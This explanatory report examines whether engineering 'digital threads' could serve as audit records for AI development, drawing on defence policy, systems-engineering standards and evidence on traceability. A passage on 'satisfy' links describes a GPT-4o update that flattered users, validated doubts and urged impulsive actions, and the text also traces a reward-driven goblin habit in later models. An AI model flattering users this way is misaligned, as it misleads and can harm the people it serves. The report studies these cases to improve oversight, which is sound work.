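# Digital Threads as Audit Records for AI Development

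## What a digital thread is and what an audit of an AI system needs

A digital thread is a set of linked, version-controlled records that follows an engineered product from its purpose and requirements through design, test and use. The US Air Force promoted the idea for aircraft, so that an engineer looking at a part could find the requirement it meets, the design decisions behind it and the tests it passed. AI developers also write requirements, choose data, make design decisions and run tests. If they linked records of this work in the same way, an independent party might be able to examine how a deployed AI system was developed and trace a particular behaviour to the data, decision and test result behind it.

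OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company had to answer that question about its own models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models behind ChatGPT used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. In November 2025, after complaints about an overfamiliar tone, staff found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the habit had grown, and staff found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then examined reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards some outputs and penalises others, by comparing outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the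 outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

That explained the rise among Nerdy users. But mentions of goblins had risen by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the style had spread through training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many more mentions of goblins.

The data behind the habit were fine-tuning examples full of creatures, and the decision behind it was a reward for a personality that OpenAI has since retired. No evaluation score fell when the habit appeared, so there was no test result to find. Staff traced the habit after release, using production traffic, reward scores and training data that outsiders do not normally see. Linked records would have shortened the search by listing which rewards and datasets went into which model, but staff would still have needed experiments to identify the cause.

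### From *Global Horizons* to Instruction 5000.97

Histories of the term usually begin with *Global Horizons* (2013), a technology forecast by a US Air Force task force. Alia-Novobilski, in *Digital Thread laces decision-making, data for Air Force acquisition*, traces the concept to the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2007, though the laboratory published the article and so has some interest in the claim. The task force discussed the thread in its chapter on manufacturing, where it complained that complex systems took 15 to 20 years to develop. It described the thread as "advanced modeling and simulation tools that link" materials, design, processing and manufacturing, and recommended pilot programmes running from concept to disposal. Its closest remark to auditing was that archived digital descriptions would make later re-engineering easier.

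Brench Boden, a technical lead at the laboratory, gave Alia-Novobilski an example closer to an auditor's concerns. A factory finds that a subassembly does not conform to its specification, investigates, and repairs or replaces it. People don't always document the reason, which might be a bad process, an operator's mistake, a supplier or a poor design. Years later, the subassembly causes problems in maintenance, and people ask why it was built that way. Boden wanted the thread to hold "the why" along with the data. This is demanding because design software saves drawings automatically, but a person has to write down the reasons.

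Singh and Willcox, in *Engineering Design with Digital Thread* (2018), treat the thread as a "data-driven architecture" linking information from every stage of a product's life. They model it mathematically, writing the thread at design stage *t* as *D*<sub>t</sub>. Designers make decisions *u*<sub>t</sub>, including what to measure, and collect data *d*<sub>t</sub>. A transition model *Φ*<sub>t</sub> describes how the thread then changes. Their worked example is a rib inside an aircraft wing, whose loads, material properties and manufacturing times the designers know only roughly. Strain sensors on the first generation of ribs reveal the real loads, so the next generation can be less conservative. Designers use the thread here to make the next design decision. An auditor would want to trace it from the present state back to the decisions that produced it, and can do so only if somebody has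 kept the earlier states.

The Department of Defense made the idea policy in *DoD Instruction 5000.97 Digital Engineering* (2023), which took effect on 21 December 2023. Defence programmes begun after that date must use digital engineering unless the official with authority over the programme grants an exception. Older programmes may use it where practical, beneficial and affordable. In September 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, still included the Instruction in its official list, *DoW Issuances*, with no change recorded.

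The Instruction's glossary defines a digital thread as an "extensible and configurable analytical framework" that lets decision makers "access, integrate, and transform data into actionable information". This is vague enough that a good dashboard might satisfy it. A more useful provision covers engineering models, which are descriptions of a system, unlike AI models, which are trained networks. Engineering models should be traceable "from operational capabilities through requirements", and then through design, production, testing and the training of people to sustainment, the upkeep of the system in service. An auditor could check a programme against this provision by picking an item at one end and trying to trace it to the other. The wording leaves programmes some leeway, though, because they *must* keep configuration control over their models, but the models only *should* be traceable.

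The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) gives a later definition that is closer to what an audit needs. It describes a thread as giving traceability of "data, decisions, and artifacts", whereas the Instruction describes the thread's purpose as informing the people who make decisions.

The Instruction's other central term is "authoritative source of truth". Its glossary defines this as the "reference point for models and data" throughout a system's life, which connects controlled versions and preserves their history. A year earlier, the Department of Defense's *Digital Engineering Fundamentals* (2022) used the same term for a person, governing body or system that applies judgement and rules to "proclaim a digital artifact is valid". An auditor needs both kinds of source to know which version is authoritative and why.

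Writers often mention the digital thread together with the digital twin. A twin is a simulation of one physical object, such as an individual aircraft, that engineers keep updating with data from that object. A thread is the linked record they can use to build and update the twin. It also holds requirements, design decisions and tests that aren't specific to any one aircraft.

### Engineering models, baselines and configuration control

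Model-based systems engineering (MBSE) records requirements, design and verification in structured digital models instead of documents. For example, a wing rib may be required to bear a certain load. In document-based work, engineers copy that figure from the specification into calculations and test plans, and eventually the copies no longer match. In MBSE, the requirement is a single object linked to the rib that satisfies it and the test that verifies it. When someone changes the load, software can list every design element and test affected. This is an example of traceability, the ability to list everything an artefact came from and everything that came from it. An artefact is any stored object the process makes or uses: a requirement, a drawing, a test report or, in AI, a dataset.

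Links between artefacts are of little use if the artefacts keep changing without notice, so programmes set baselines. A baseline is a set of artefact versions that a programme freezes and approves together. Under configuration control, every artefact has an identified version, and nobody alters the approved set unless the change is recorded and someone with the authority has accepted it. Under the Instruction, programmes should verify and validate the baselines of their engineering models before technical milestones. According to the Department of War's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026), the final product baseline then forms the basis for production, sustainment and upgrades. When a programme claims that a system passed its tests, an auditor can use the baseline to identify which version was tested and which tests it passed.

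Where to store the records is a separate choice. A central thread gathers them into one repository, which seems to be what Boden meant by a "centralized framework". In a federated thread, each record stays in the system that produced it, perhaps a supplier's drawing database or a laboratory's test archive, and the thread consists of identifiers, links and common rules for retrieving records. Definitions tend toward one or the other. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Digital Engineering Thread*, the thread itself "serves as the primary or authoritative source of truth" until the product is dismantled. Under the Instruction, threads connect authoritative data, which can be stored in many places.

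A central repository is easier to search and to open to an outsider. It also puts all the confidential information in one place, and the Instruction acknowledges that aggregating information raises security and privacy risks. Federation lets a supplier keep control of its own designs. But a supplier who deletes, renames or overwrites a file leaves a dead link or, worse, a working link to the wrong content, and an auditor needs permission from every owner along the thread. The Department of Defense accepts in the Instruction that customers, regulators, contractors, suppliers or operators must sometimes take part before a thread is complete. AI products often involve several companies too, with data from one, a model from another and the finished service from a third. Federation is probably the only option when a thread crosses company lines.

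### How developers make and release an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. The stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out. The first is data collection and curation, in which developers gather text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from.

In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Checkpoints suit a digital thread well because a stored file can be kept unchanged.

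The base model then goes through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, based either on human preferences or on a check, such as whether a piece of code works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list evaluation as a separate stage of AI development. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. This matters to an auditor because the final passing score may come after many attempts, in which case the tests meant to evaluate the model also helped select it.

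For deployment, developers build a system by combining one or more AI models with other components: an interface, filters, web access, and software that lets the model plan and act. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The candidate system must pass a release gate, which is a check or approval, before users get it. Users then get the deployed configuration, which consists of everything that determines the running system's behaviour: checkpoint, instructions, tools, retrieval sources and runtime settings. After release, developers continue to change the system by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts.

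The goblin habit shows why the configuration has to include more than the model's weights. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool, and then published a command that let users remove the instruction. The weights were the same with or without the instruction, so an auditor who examined only the checkpoint would have described a different product from the one most Codex users had.

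### Three levels of audit question

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit is meant to provide assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power was used in training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. An auditor must also be free to conclude that the evidence does not support the claim.

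ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by who conducts them: the organisation itself (first party), a customer or other interested outsider (second party), or a certifier or statutory auditor (third party). OpenAI's goblin inquiry, which it called an "audit", was a first-party audit under this scheme. An audit also needs criteria to measure against, and the guidelines list published standards, laws and the organisation's own policies among the possibilities. If a developer never wrote down what a model must achieve before release, and no law or standard sets a requirement, the auditor can describe what happened but has nothing to compare it with.

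The simplest questions are about origin, such as which datasets, rewards and training runs produced a checkpoint. A lineage graph has artefacts as nodes and the steps that turned some into others as links, so an auditor can answer these questions by listing everything upstream of a node. For GPT-5.4 this list would have included the Nerdy reward, and for GPT-5.5 it could have shown where the goblin-filled fine-tuning examples came from.

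Questions about how items in the record relate are harder to answer. An auditor may need to know whether the evaluation ran on the configuration that users receive, whether every requirement has a test, or whether anyone checked if a reward for one personality changed the model's behaviour under the others. The auditor can't answer these questions from ancestry alone, because a test report and a product can descend from the same checkpoint but involve different instructions or tools. The record needs links labelled by type of connection, such as "this test verifies this requirement" or "this person approved this candidate".

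An auditor also has to judge whether the evidence justified the release. Even if every link is present and correct, and the records show a named evaluation on the right configuration, a score above the threshold and a manager's approval, the evaluation may have measured the wrong thing or the threshold may have been too low. A thread can show what the approver knew, when, and under which rule, but not whether that was enough. One example is whether OpenAI was right to suppress the goblins in GPT-5.5 with an instruction when it could have retrained the model. Hardly anyone minds that choice when the problem is goblins, but if the model had been understating drug doses, the same records would have started a serious dispute.

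At all three levels, the thread is the developer's own account of its work. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out material deception at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Records that a developer writes, stores and can rewrite undetected belong at the low end of this scale, however well linked they are.

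### The assumption that artefacts hold still

A digital thread assumes that each artefact stays unchanged long enough for someone to identify, link and check it. It also assumes that one version of each artefact is authoritative at any moment, so that two people who follow the same link find the same thing. Under the Instruction, sources of truth should be "current, consistent, enduring, and authoritative". Being current is in tension with being enduring, and engineers reconcile the two through version control. The old version stays where it was, the new one gets its own identifier, and the baseline determines which is in force.

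This works for aircraft because changes are made in separate steps, with time between them for review. In Singh and Willcox's mathematical model, the thread also moves in steps, from one numbered stage to the next, and manufacturing alone can take weeks or months.

AI development partly fits the assumption. A checkpoint can be as fixed as any drawing, and developers can freeze a dataset, but the system around them changes faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models, surrounding software and user behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading "within days or weeks". OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 while it was still looking for the source of the goblins. When developers continually retrain a model, both parts of the assumption become harder to meet.

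## How well digital threads have worked in engineering

The benefits of a digital thread are easy to see on a small part, where anyone can follow the links by hand. It is harder to tell whether threads pay for themselves on large programmes and whether their records stay complete for years, and engineers have collected surprisingly little evidence on either question.

### One bracket, before and after a change

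Suppose a small aircraft has a metal bracket that holds a battery. The battery must stay in place during a hard landing. An engineer turns this need into a requirement that the bracket carry 1,000 newtons without bending permanently. A designer draws a bracket 3 millimetres thick. The programme tests parts at one and a half times the required load, so a test engineer writes a procedure for pulling on the bracket with 1,500 newtons, and the bracket holds when tested.

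In a digital thread, each of these items is a separate artefact with its own version number, and the links between them have types. A *refine* link joins the general need to the more exact requirement. A *satisfy* link joins the drawing to the requirement and records the designer's claim that the drawing meets it. A *verify* link joins the test procedure to the requirement it checks. The test result links to the procedure and to the version of the bracket that the engineers pulled on.

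*Module 9*, a set of online course notes on checking designs, explains that a *verify* link belongs to a test case that ends in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A *satisfy* link only declares something about a design element. A designer can add one on the day the drawing is finished, before anyone has made the part, so an auditor can't treat the number of *satisfy* links as a count of passed tests.

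Now the programme chooses a heavier battery, and the required load rises to 1,400 newtons. The engineer saves a second version of the requirement. Software follows the links from it and flags the drawing, the test procedure and the old result. The designer has to recalculate whether 3 millimetres is enough, and the test engineer has to raise the test load to 2,100 newtons and run the test again. Nobody has to repeat the corrosion test, because it verifies a different requirement. If the designer makes the bracket thicker, the software will also follow the links from the drawing and may flag the aircraft's weight budget.

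The old result could easily mislead someone, because the bracket held 1,500 newtons and still appears to meet the new requirement of 1,400. But the margin has shrunk from 50% to 7%. The old certificate might stay where it was in a folder of documents, whereas a well-kept thread keeps the result attached to the first version of the requirement and shows no passing test for the second version until somebody runs one.

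NASA's software engineering handbook recommends two-way traceability partly so that teams build only what the requirements call for. A reviewer can follow the links forward from the requirements to find any that lack a test, and backward from the design to find features that nobody asked for.

This all depends on someone having made the links. The bolts that hold the bracket also carry the load, but if nobody linked them to the requirement, the software will not flag them when the load rises. Even complete links can be hard to interpret. The consultancy Webel points out that several design elements may jointly satisfy one requirement, making it hard to check what each contributes. It has suggested that the modelling language should let engineers verify the claim for each element separately.

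### Carrying the links between tools

The requirement, the drawing and the test result for a real bracket would probably be in three different programs, perhaps at three different companies. The links are only useful if those programs can exchange them.

One standard for this is the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), which engineers use to describe a system's requirements, structure, behaviour and verification cases. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, published the first version in 2007. Version 2.0 has been a formal specification since September 2025, according to OMG (2025). OMG's *Systems Modeling API and Services* (2025), which became formal in the same month, defines a programming interface through which other software can read and query an engineering model. This could help auditors query the links themselves instead of relying on the developer's exported reports.

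Adoption of SysML 2.0 is at an early stage. The Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture's *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026) advises US defence programmes to write a transition plan, learn the new notation and interface, and then try a practice model and a pilot. In June 2026, OMG began certifying users of the language (OMG, 2026). Certifying the tools may take longer, because OMG's issue list for the interface, *Systems Modeling API and Services (SystemsModelingAPI) 1.0 FTF*, includes unfinished work on conformance tests for the functions that query models, tag versions, and compare and merge them. An auditor would need the comparison function to see what changed between two baselines. The German standards body DIN lists SysML 2.0 as a committee draft for an international standard, in a project begun in April 2026.

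Open Services for Lifecycle Collaboration (OSLC) is a family of standards that suits a federated thread. Every artefact gets a web address, and tools store links to addresses in other tools. The standards body OASIS (2021) approved the requirements standard in June 2021 and the core and query standards that August. By October 2023, OASIS counted nine published specifications. The OASIS vocabulary for change management defines link types such as "affectsRequirement", "affectsTestResult" and "testedByTestCase". With these, the request to fit a heavier battery could become an artefact, linked to the load requirement and to the test result it put in doubt. OASIS intends another specification, Tracked Resource Set, partly to help tools keep up with large collections of records that change continually.

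The two families are beginning to connect. OSLC has a specification for linking SysML 2.0 elements to change requests, requirements and test cases held elsewhere. But none of these standards can establish that a link is correct. A tool can follow every rule and still record that a test verifies an unrelated requirement.

### Design decisions under uncertainty

The bracket's thread helps engineers respond to a change. The thread that Singh and Willcox model is meant to guide the next design decision, and their transition model updates it at each stage:

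*D*<sub>t+1</sub> = *Φ*<sub>t</sub>(*D*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>, *d*<sub>t</sub>)

The thread *D*<sub>t</sub> has three kinds of content. One is a set of probability distributions for the things designers do not know, *y*<sub>t</sub>, such as the loads on a wing rib. The others are the specifications and history of each product, and the methods and tools available. When new data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the distributions:

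*p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *D*<sub>t+1</sub>) = *p*(*d*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub>t</sub>, *D*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>) × *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *D*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>) / *p*(*d*<sub>t</sub> | *D*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t</sub>)

The last factor in the numerator represents what the designers believed about the unknown quantity before the measurement. The factor before it is the probability of getting that measurement if the quantity had a particular value. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the sensors on a rib record less strain than expected, low loads become more probable.

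Designers then pick the decision that minimises the expected cost of this stage, *r*<sub>t</sub>, plus the expected cost of later stages:

*V*<sub>t</sub>(*D*<sub>t</sub>) = min E[*r*<sub>t</sub> + *γV*<sub>t+1</sub>(*D*<sub>t+1</sub>)]

They may consider only designs they expect not to break. The discount factor *γ* (0 ≤ *γ* < 1) sets how much future costs count. When *γ* is above zero, it can be worth paying more for the present rib if its data will make the next one cheaper.

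For their worked problem, Singh and Willcox set *γ* to zero and used synthetic data to compare two sequences. In one, designers test small samples of the material, then build and deploy two ribs, one after the other. In the other, they deploy the first rib, test the material, then deploy the second. At the start, the designers overestimated the loads by 50% and underestimated the material's strength by 10%.

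Testing the material first cost less overall. The designers learned early that the material was stronger than they had assumed, so they could make even the first rib thinner. Strength affected the total cost more than the loads did, although the initial error in strength was much smaller. An engineer can use that result to decide which uncertainty to reduce first. But the cost measure was based mainly on the rib's geometry and left out whatever a company loses by deploying later. Both sequences also used the thread, so the comparison doesn't show how much better either was than designing without one.

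A digital thread can also leave out data that auditors need. Singh and Willcox want the thread to hold the least information needed for efficient decisions, so they summarise past measurements in "sufficient statistics", which keep all the information in the data about the unknown quantities. For a load, these might be a mean and a variance. Designers can then work without the raw readings. An auditor still needs them, because it is impossible to tell from a mean and a variance that somebody left out the readings from an inconvenient sensor.

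### Evidence that the benefits are real

Henderson and Salado, in *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021), reviewed the major systems engineering journals and conference proceedings for evidence supporting the claimed benefits of MBSE. They classed the evidence as measured, observed but not formally measured, perceived (claimed without evidence), or supported by a citation to other work. Two thirds of the claimed benefits had only perceived evidence, and two papers reported measurements. Henderson and Salado judged the evidence inconclusive.

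The counts appear in *Benchmarking the Benefits and Current Maturity of Digital Engineering/Model-Based SE*, a briefing by McDermott, Hutchison and colleagues for the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university consortium funded by the US Department of Defense. It lists 847 papers that mentioned MBSE, of which 360 mentioned a benefit. Of those 360, 236 reported perceived gains, 114 relied on references, 27 reported observed gains and 2 reported measured gains, though the classes overlap slightly. Henderson and Salado both worked on the briefing, so it gives more detail on the same research but isn't independent evidence.

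The briefing also breaks down the most cited benefits:

| Claimed benefit | Measured | Observed | Perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors or defects | 2 | 26 | 16 |
| Better traceability | 1 | 9 | 61 |
| Better collaboration and information sharing | 0 | 11 | 68 |
| Less time | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Lower cost | 0 | 4 | 33 |

The best-supported claim is that MBSE reduces errors. Better traceability, the benefit that an audit depends on most, is among the most commonly claimed, but only one measurement supports it. Although MBSE consists largely of making links, traceability still needs to be measured, because links can be wrong or out of date and somebody has to check them.

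McDermott and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, most of them systems engineers, about the business value they were getting from consistent management of their engineering models. Of those surveyed, 70 described a benefit, 18 said they had achieved no value and 23 did not answer. These answers are encouraging, but they are again perceptions of benefit rather than measurements.

Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering*, still called the evidence "largely anecdotal" and tried to improve on it by studying a US Navy team that makes preliminary designs for changes to equipment already in service. According to their abstract, digital engineering could cut the median duration of a project by 50.1% and the standard deviation by 41.5%. Median savings ranged from about 14% to about 89%, depending on the kind of task.

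Those savings are simulated. Shefa and Topcu modeled the team's current process and the same process as it might run under the Department of Defense's digital engineering policy, then compared the two. The savings therefore depend on their assumptions about how well the new process would work. Their findings about the existing process are firmer, because they collected data from the team. Projects ran late partly because people exchanged information by hand, worked from incomplete or misaligned requirements, and lacked up-to-date configuration data. The last of these is a documented case of engineering records falling behind the equipment they describe.

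Digital threads have sometimes succeeded, however. Singh and Willcox cite work in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, where applying digital thread principles shortened design and production times and made parts more uniform, but they give no figures.

### Traceability in an experiment and in safety submissions

Researchers can test parts of a thread more easily than a whole one. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed ran a controlled experiment in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects that other people had written. Participants had traceability links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

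This is the best evidence here that links help people, and the task resembles an auditor's, since both involve finding the relevant parts of a system that somebody else built. But the two figures don't include the work of making the links and keeping them current. They also come from a setting in which nobody had a reason to hide anything.

Outside the laboratory, the links are often poor. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mader, Jones and colleagues examined the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. They found nine widespread problems that affected the regulator's ability to evaluate the products' safety promptly. They wrote that weak traceability information casts doubt on a product when it should create confidence.

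Ten submissions is a small sample, but the problem also occurs outside medicine. A text published by Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes a comparison of projects with technical guidelines from the car, aviation, medical and space industries. All the projects had tried to follow the guidelines to some extent, but their traceability fell significantly short of what was prescribed. The same text gives two reasons for prescribing traceability. It can show directly that a manufacturer explored particular hazards and dealt with them, and its presence is an indirect sign of good practice. The indirect sign can be misleading, because a manufacturer can produce a table of links shortly before a submission without having used any of them in the work.

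Links also go out of date after approval. Safety assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, are hard to maintain as the system evolves because safety analysis and development are disconnected (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023, *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*). The trade publication 24x7 Magazine describes medical devices whose makers released changes without updating the design controls, which left the risk assessments out of date. The magazine attributes recalls to such failures and says better links could have prevented them, though that is difficult to prove.

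### Digital threads in US weapons testing

The US Department of Defense has promoted digital threads for longer than most organisations, so its testers ought to be using them. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the department's testing policies with practices it had found at leading companies, including the use of digital twins and threads. It also read the planning documents of eight weapons programmes.

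The policies on developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design, and operational testing, which checks a system in realistic conditions, did not establish whether testers should have access to a programme's digital thread. Instruction 5000.97 stated that the department would develop digital threads but did not describe how testers would use them. GAO also found no evidence in the programme documents that the department had put the leading practices into operation. None of the acquisition strategies and test plans it reviewed from the Air Force, Army or Navy addressed the use of digital twins and threads for iterative testing, in which teams test and improve a design in repeated cycles.

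Testers also had trouble getting engineering models and data. Air Force officials told GAO that testers depend on acquisition staff to obtain these through the contract, and that getting them from the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The acquisition strategy for the T-7A, a training aircraft, did not provide for timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for input when they wrote their acquisition strategies.

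GAO examined policies and plans, so it may have missed an excellent thread that a contractor kept but those documents didn't mention. Such a thread would still be of little use to an independent tester who could not open it. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that the department had not yet fully implemented GAO's recommendations on testing, digital engineering and related policies, some of which date from 2022.

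### One-off programmes and repeated training runs

Defenders of digital engineering reasonably attribute the lack of measurements to the difficulty of comparing programmes. A navy does not build the same aircraft carrier twice, once with a thread and once without, and different programmes have different staff, suppliers and technical problems. If one finishes earlier, nobody can be sure why. McDermott and colleagues add that there are "no universal metrics" for digital transformation, so each organisation must choose its own, which makes results hard to compare between companies.

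This explains why the evidence is weak, but it does not make the benefits more certain. It also does not apply to everything a thread is supposed to do. Mäder and Egyed tested whether links help people make correct changes without having to compare two large projects. A regulator can likewise sample links from a submission and count how many lead to the right version of the right test.

AI developers have less of an excuse, because they train models repeatedly and can run small versions of the process cheaply. A developer could add a reward or some examples to a small model's training to plant a harmless habit, like the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. It could then give one group of investigators linked records and another group the same files without the links, and compare how long each group took to find the cause and how often each blamed the wrong one. An outside auditor could run the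 same exercise but break a few links to test whether investigators notice.

Experience in engineering supports fairly modest expectations for digital threads in AI development. Good links would probably help people find what a change affected. There is much less reason to expect developers to keep the links complete without being checked, since manufacturers sent weak links even to a regulator that was going to read them. An AI developer that wants its thread to serve as an audit record would have to budget for maintaining the links. It would also have to agree on the auditor's access before the work starts, which is when Air Force testers would have liked to settle theirs.

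## Linking strategy, requirements and training decisions

In the bracket example, links connect a load of 1,000 newtons to a drawing and a test, but they don't record why the programme chose that load or what else it considered. An engineer who finds the bracket years later can probably work that out from the weight of the battery. But nobody can tell from a finished AI model why its developer rewarded one kind of answer over another, or why a score of 80% was good enough. This part of the thread therefore has to store reasons as well as results.

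### From an aim to a test

An organisation's aims are usually too vague to test. A bank may want to lend fairly, but two people can examine the same loans and disagree about whether it did. Military engineers have a similar problem when a customer describes a mission without giving requirements. *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (Fazzini and Herber, 2026) suggests first writing a success statement that somebody can judge as pass or fail. Air support for ground troops might count as successful if it arrives while the commander can still use it and creates no unacceptable risk to civilians. Engineers then turn the statement into criteria for the design. Somebody still has to decide how quickly the support must arrive and how much risk is unacceptable, and an auditor will want those choices explained.

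Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, follow such a chain for a model that scores people for credit. Their test uses the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's. If a bank approved 60% of men and 39% of women, the ratio would be 0.65. In their illustration the ratio is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.80, so the model fails. The record of the test holds an identifier for each level above it, so software can trace the failure up to the policy it breaches:

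| Level | Credit example | Property in the record | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Four-Fifths Rule | policy_id | Clause 5.2 |
| Objective | Non-discriminatory credit decisions | objective_id | Clause 6.2 |
| Risk | Gender discrimination in credit approval | risk_id | Clause 6.1.2 |
| Treatment | Reweight the training examples by group | treatment_id | Clause 6.1.3 |
| Control | Disparate impact ratio of at least 0.80 | metric_key, operator, threshold | Annex A |

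The Four-Fifths Rule comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines on employment discrimination, so it is an odd standard for a credit model under European law. The record shows an auditor that 0.80 came from this rule, which the code alone would not show. The auditor can then object that a rule of thumb for American hiring doesn't suit European lending.

The record format is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for cybersecurity. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires it. Organisations use OSCAL to record their controls, the plan for testing them, the results and any repairs still to be made. Software can read the files, and developers can keep them under version control with the model's code.

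Cilla Ugarte and colleagues adapt OSCAL to AI by adding 16 properties. Some define the test, and one determines whether the software responds to a failure by logging it, sending an alert or stopping the run. Three others record the basis for the test's threshold: a citation or rationale, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and a reference to any consultation that informed the threshold. These three come closest to what Boden, at the Air Force Research Laboratory, called "the why".

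ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it sets policy, assesses risks and checks results. Each level of the chain corresponds to part of the standard, so a certifier could start from a clause and find the tests that put it into practice. In the other direction, test results provide evidence for the clause on evaluating performance (9.1), and unfinished repairs provide evidence for the clause on corrective action (10.1).

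OSCAL software ignores properties it does not recognise. This keeps older tools working, but an auditor using one could process a valid file without checking any of the reasons in it. Cilla Ugarte also founded the company that maintains the software, though others can inspect the code.

### Why the "satisfy" link fails for a trained network

A designer who adds a *satisfy* link from the bracket to its load requirement can point to the 3 millimetres of metal that carry the load. A trained network such as ChatGPT has no equivalent part that someone designed to stop it flattering people. Its behaviour comes from the data, the objective (what training rewards) and the optimisation procedure together, and the weights that produce one behaviour also help to produce many others. After training, researchers can sometimes find patterns inside a network that accompany a behaviour, but nobody designed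 those patterns to meet a requirement.

The *satisfy* link would be unreliable if a developer attached it instead to part of the training process, such as a reward for honest answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI believes its primary reward signal had been holding this sycophancy in check, and that several changes in the update together weakened that signal's influence. So a *satisfy* link from "do not flatter users" to the primary reward could have become false without anyone editing the reward.

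Tracing the effects of a change is harder too. When the battery gets heavier, software flags the load test but not the corrosion test. A new reward could affect almost any behaviour, even in conditions where the reward never applied, as happened with the goblins. A developer would therefore have to flag every behavioural test after every change to training. The links do little to narrow down what to retest, but they are still useful for listing possible causes after a test fails.

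### Requirements that developers can measure

The *verify* link still works, because developers can test a trained model even if they can't identify which part of it produced the passing result. The proposed fixes therefore set requirements for things developers can measure, mainly the training data and the model's performance.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried both on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Before training, the data passed the gender test but failed the age test, with a ratio of 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50. If they had set the software to block on failure, it would have stopped there. They corrected for gender by giving each training example the weight

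*w* = *P*(*g*)*P*(*y*) / *P*(*g*, *y*)

Here *P*(*g*) is the share of examples with that gender, *P*(*y*) is the share with that outcome, and *P*(*g*, *y*) is the share with both. A combination gets a weight above one if it is rarer than it would be if gender and outcome were unrelated. After training, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy was 79.5%. The age problem remained because the weights did not address it. The article gives no reason for setting the minimum at 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender.

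The gender figures also show how a well-formed record can mislead. The table of results gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes. The text gives positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail, and the article does not explain the difference. About 30% of the applicants in this dataset are labelled "bad risk", so "positive" in those rates seems to mean a bad label. If so, women receive good labels at about 0.90 times the rate men do, which passes easily. NIST's schema checks the form of a file, so it would accept any of these numbers. The record also needs to define which outcome counts as favourable.

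Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") helps teams agree on requirements and collect evidence for them. Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues designed it at the US Army's AI Integration Center and partner institutions, and describe it in *MLTEing Models*. They had noticed that data scientists could deliver an accurate model that was too slow for the product because nobody had told them about the speed requirement. In MLTE, model developers first agree on accuracy goals with their customers and test the model internally. They then meet the owners of the wider system and choose the properties the model must have. These can concern the trained model, the training procedure (including its data) or the model's performance in use. Developers measure each property, a function called a validator checks whether the result is within an acceptable range, and the software combines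 everything into a report.

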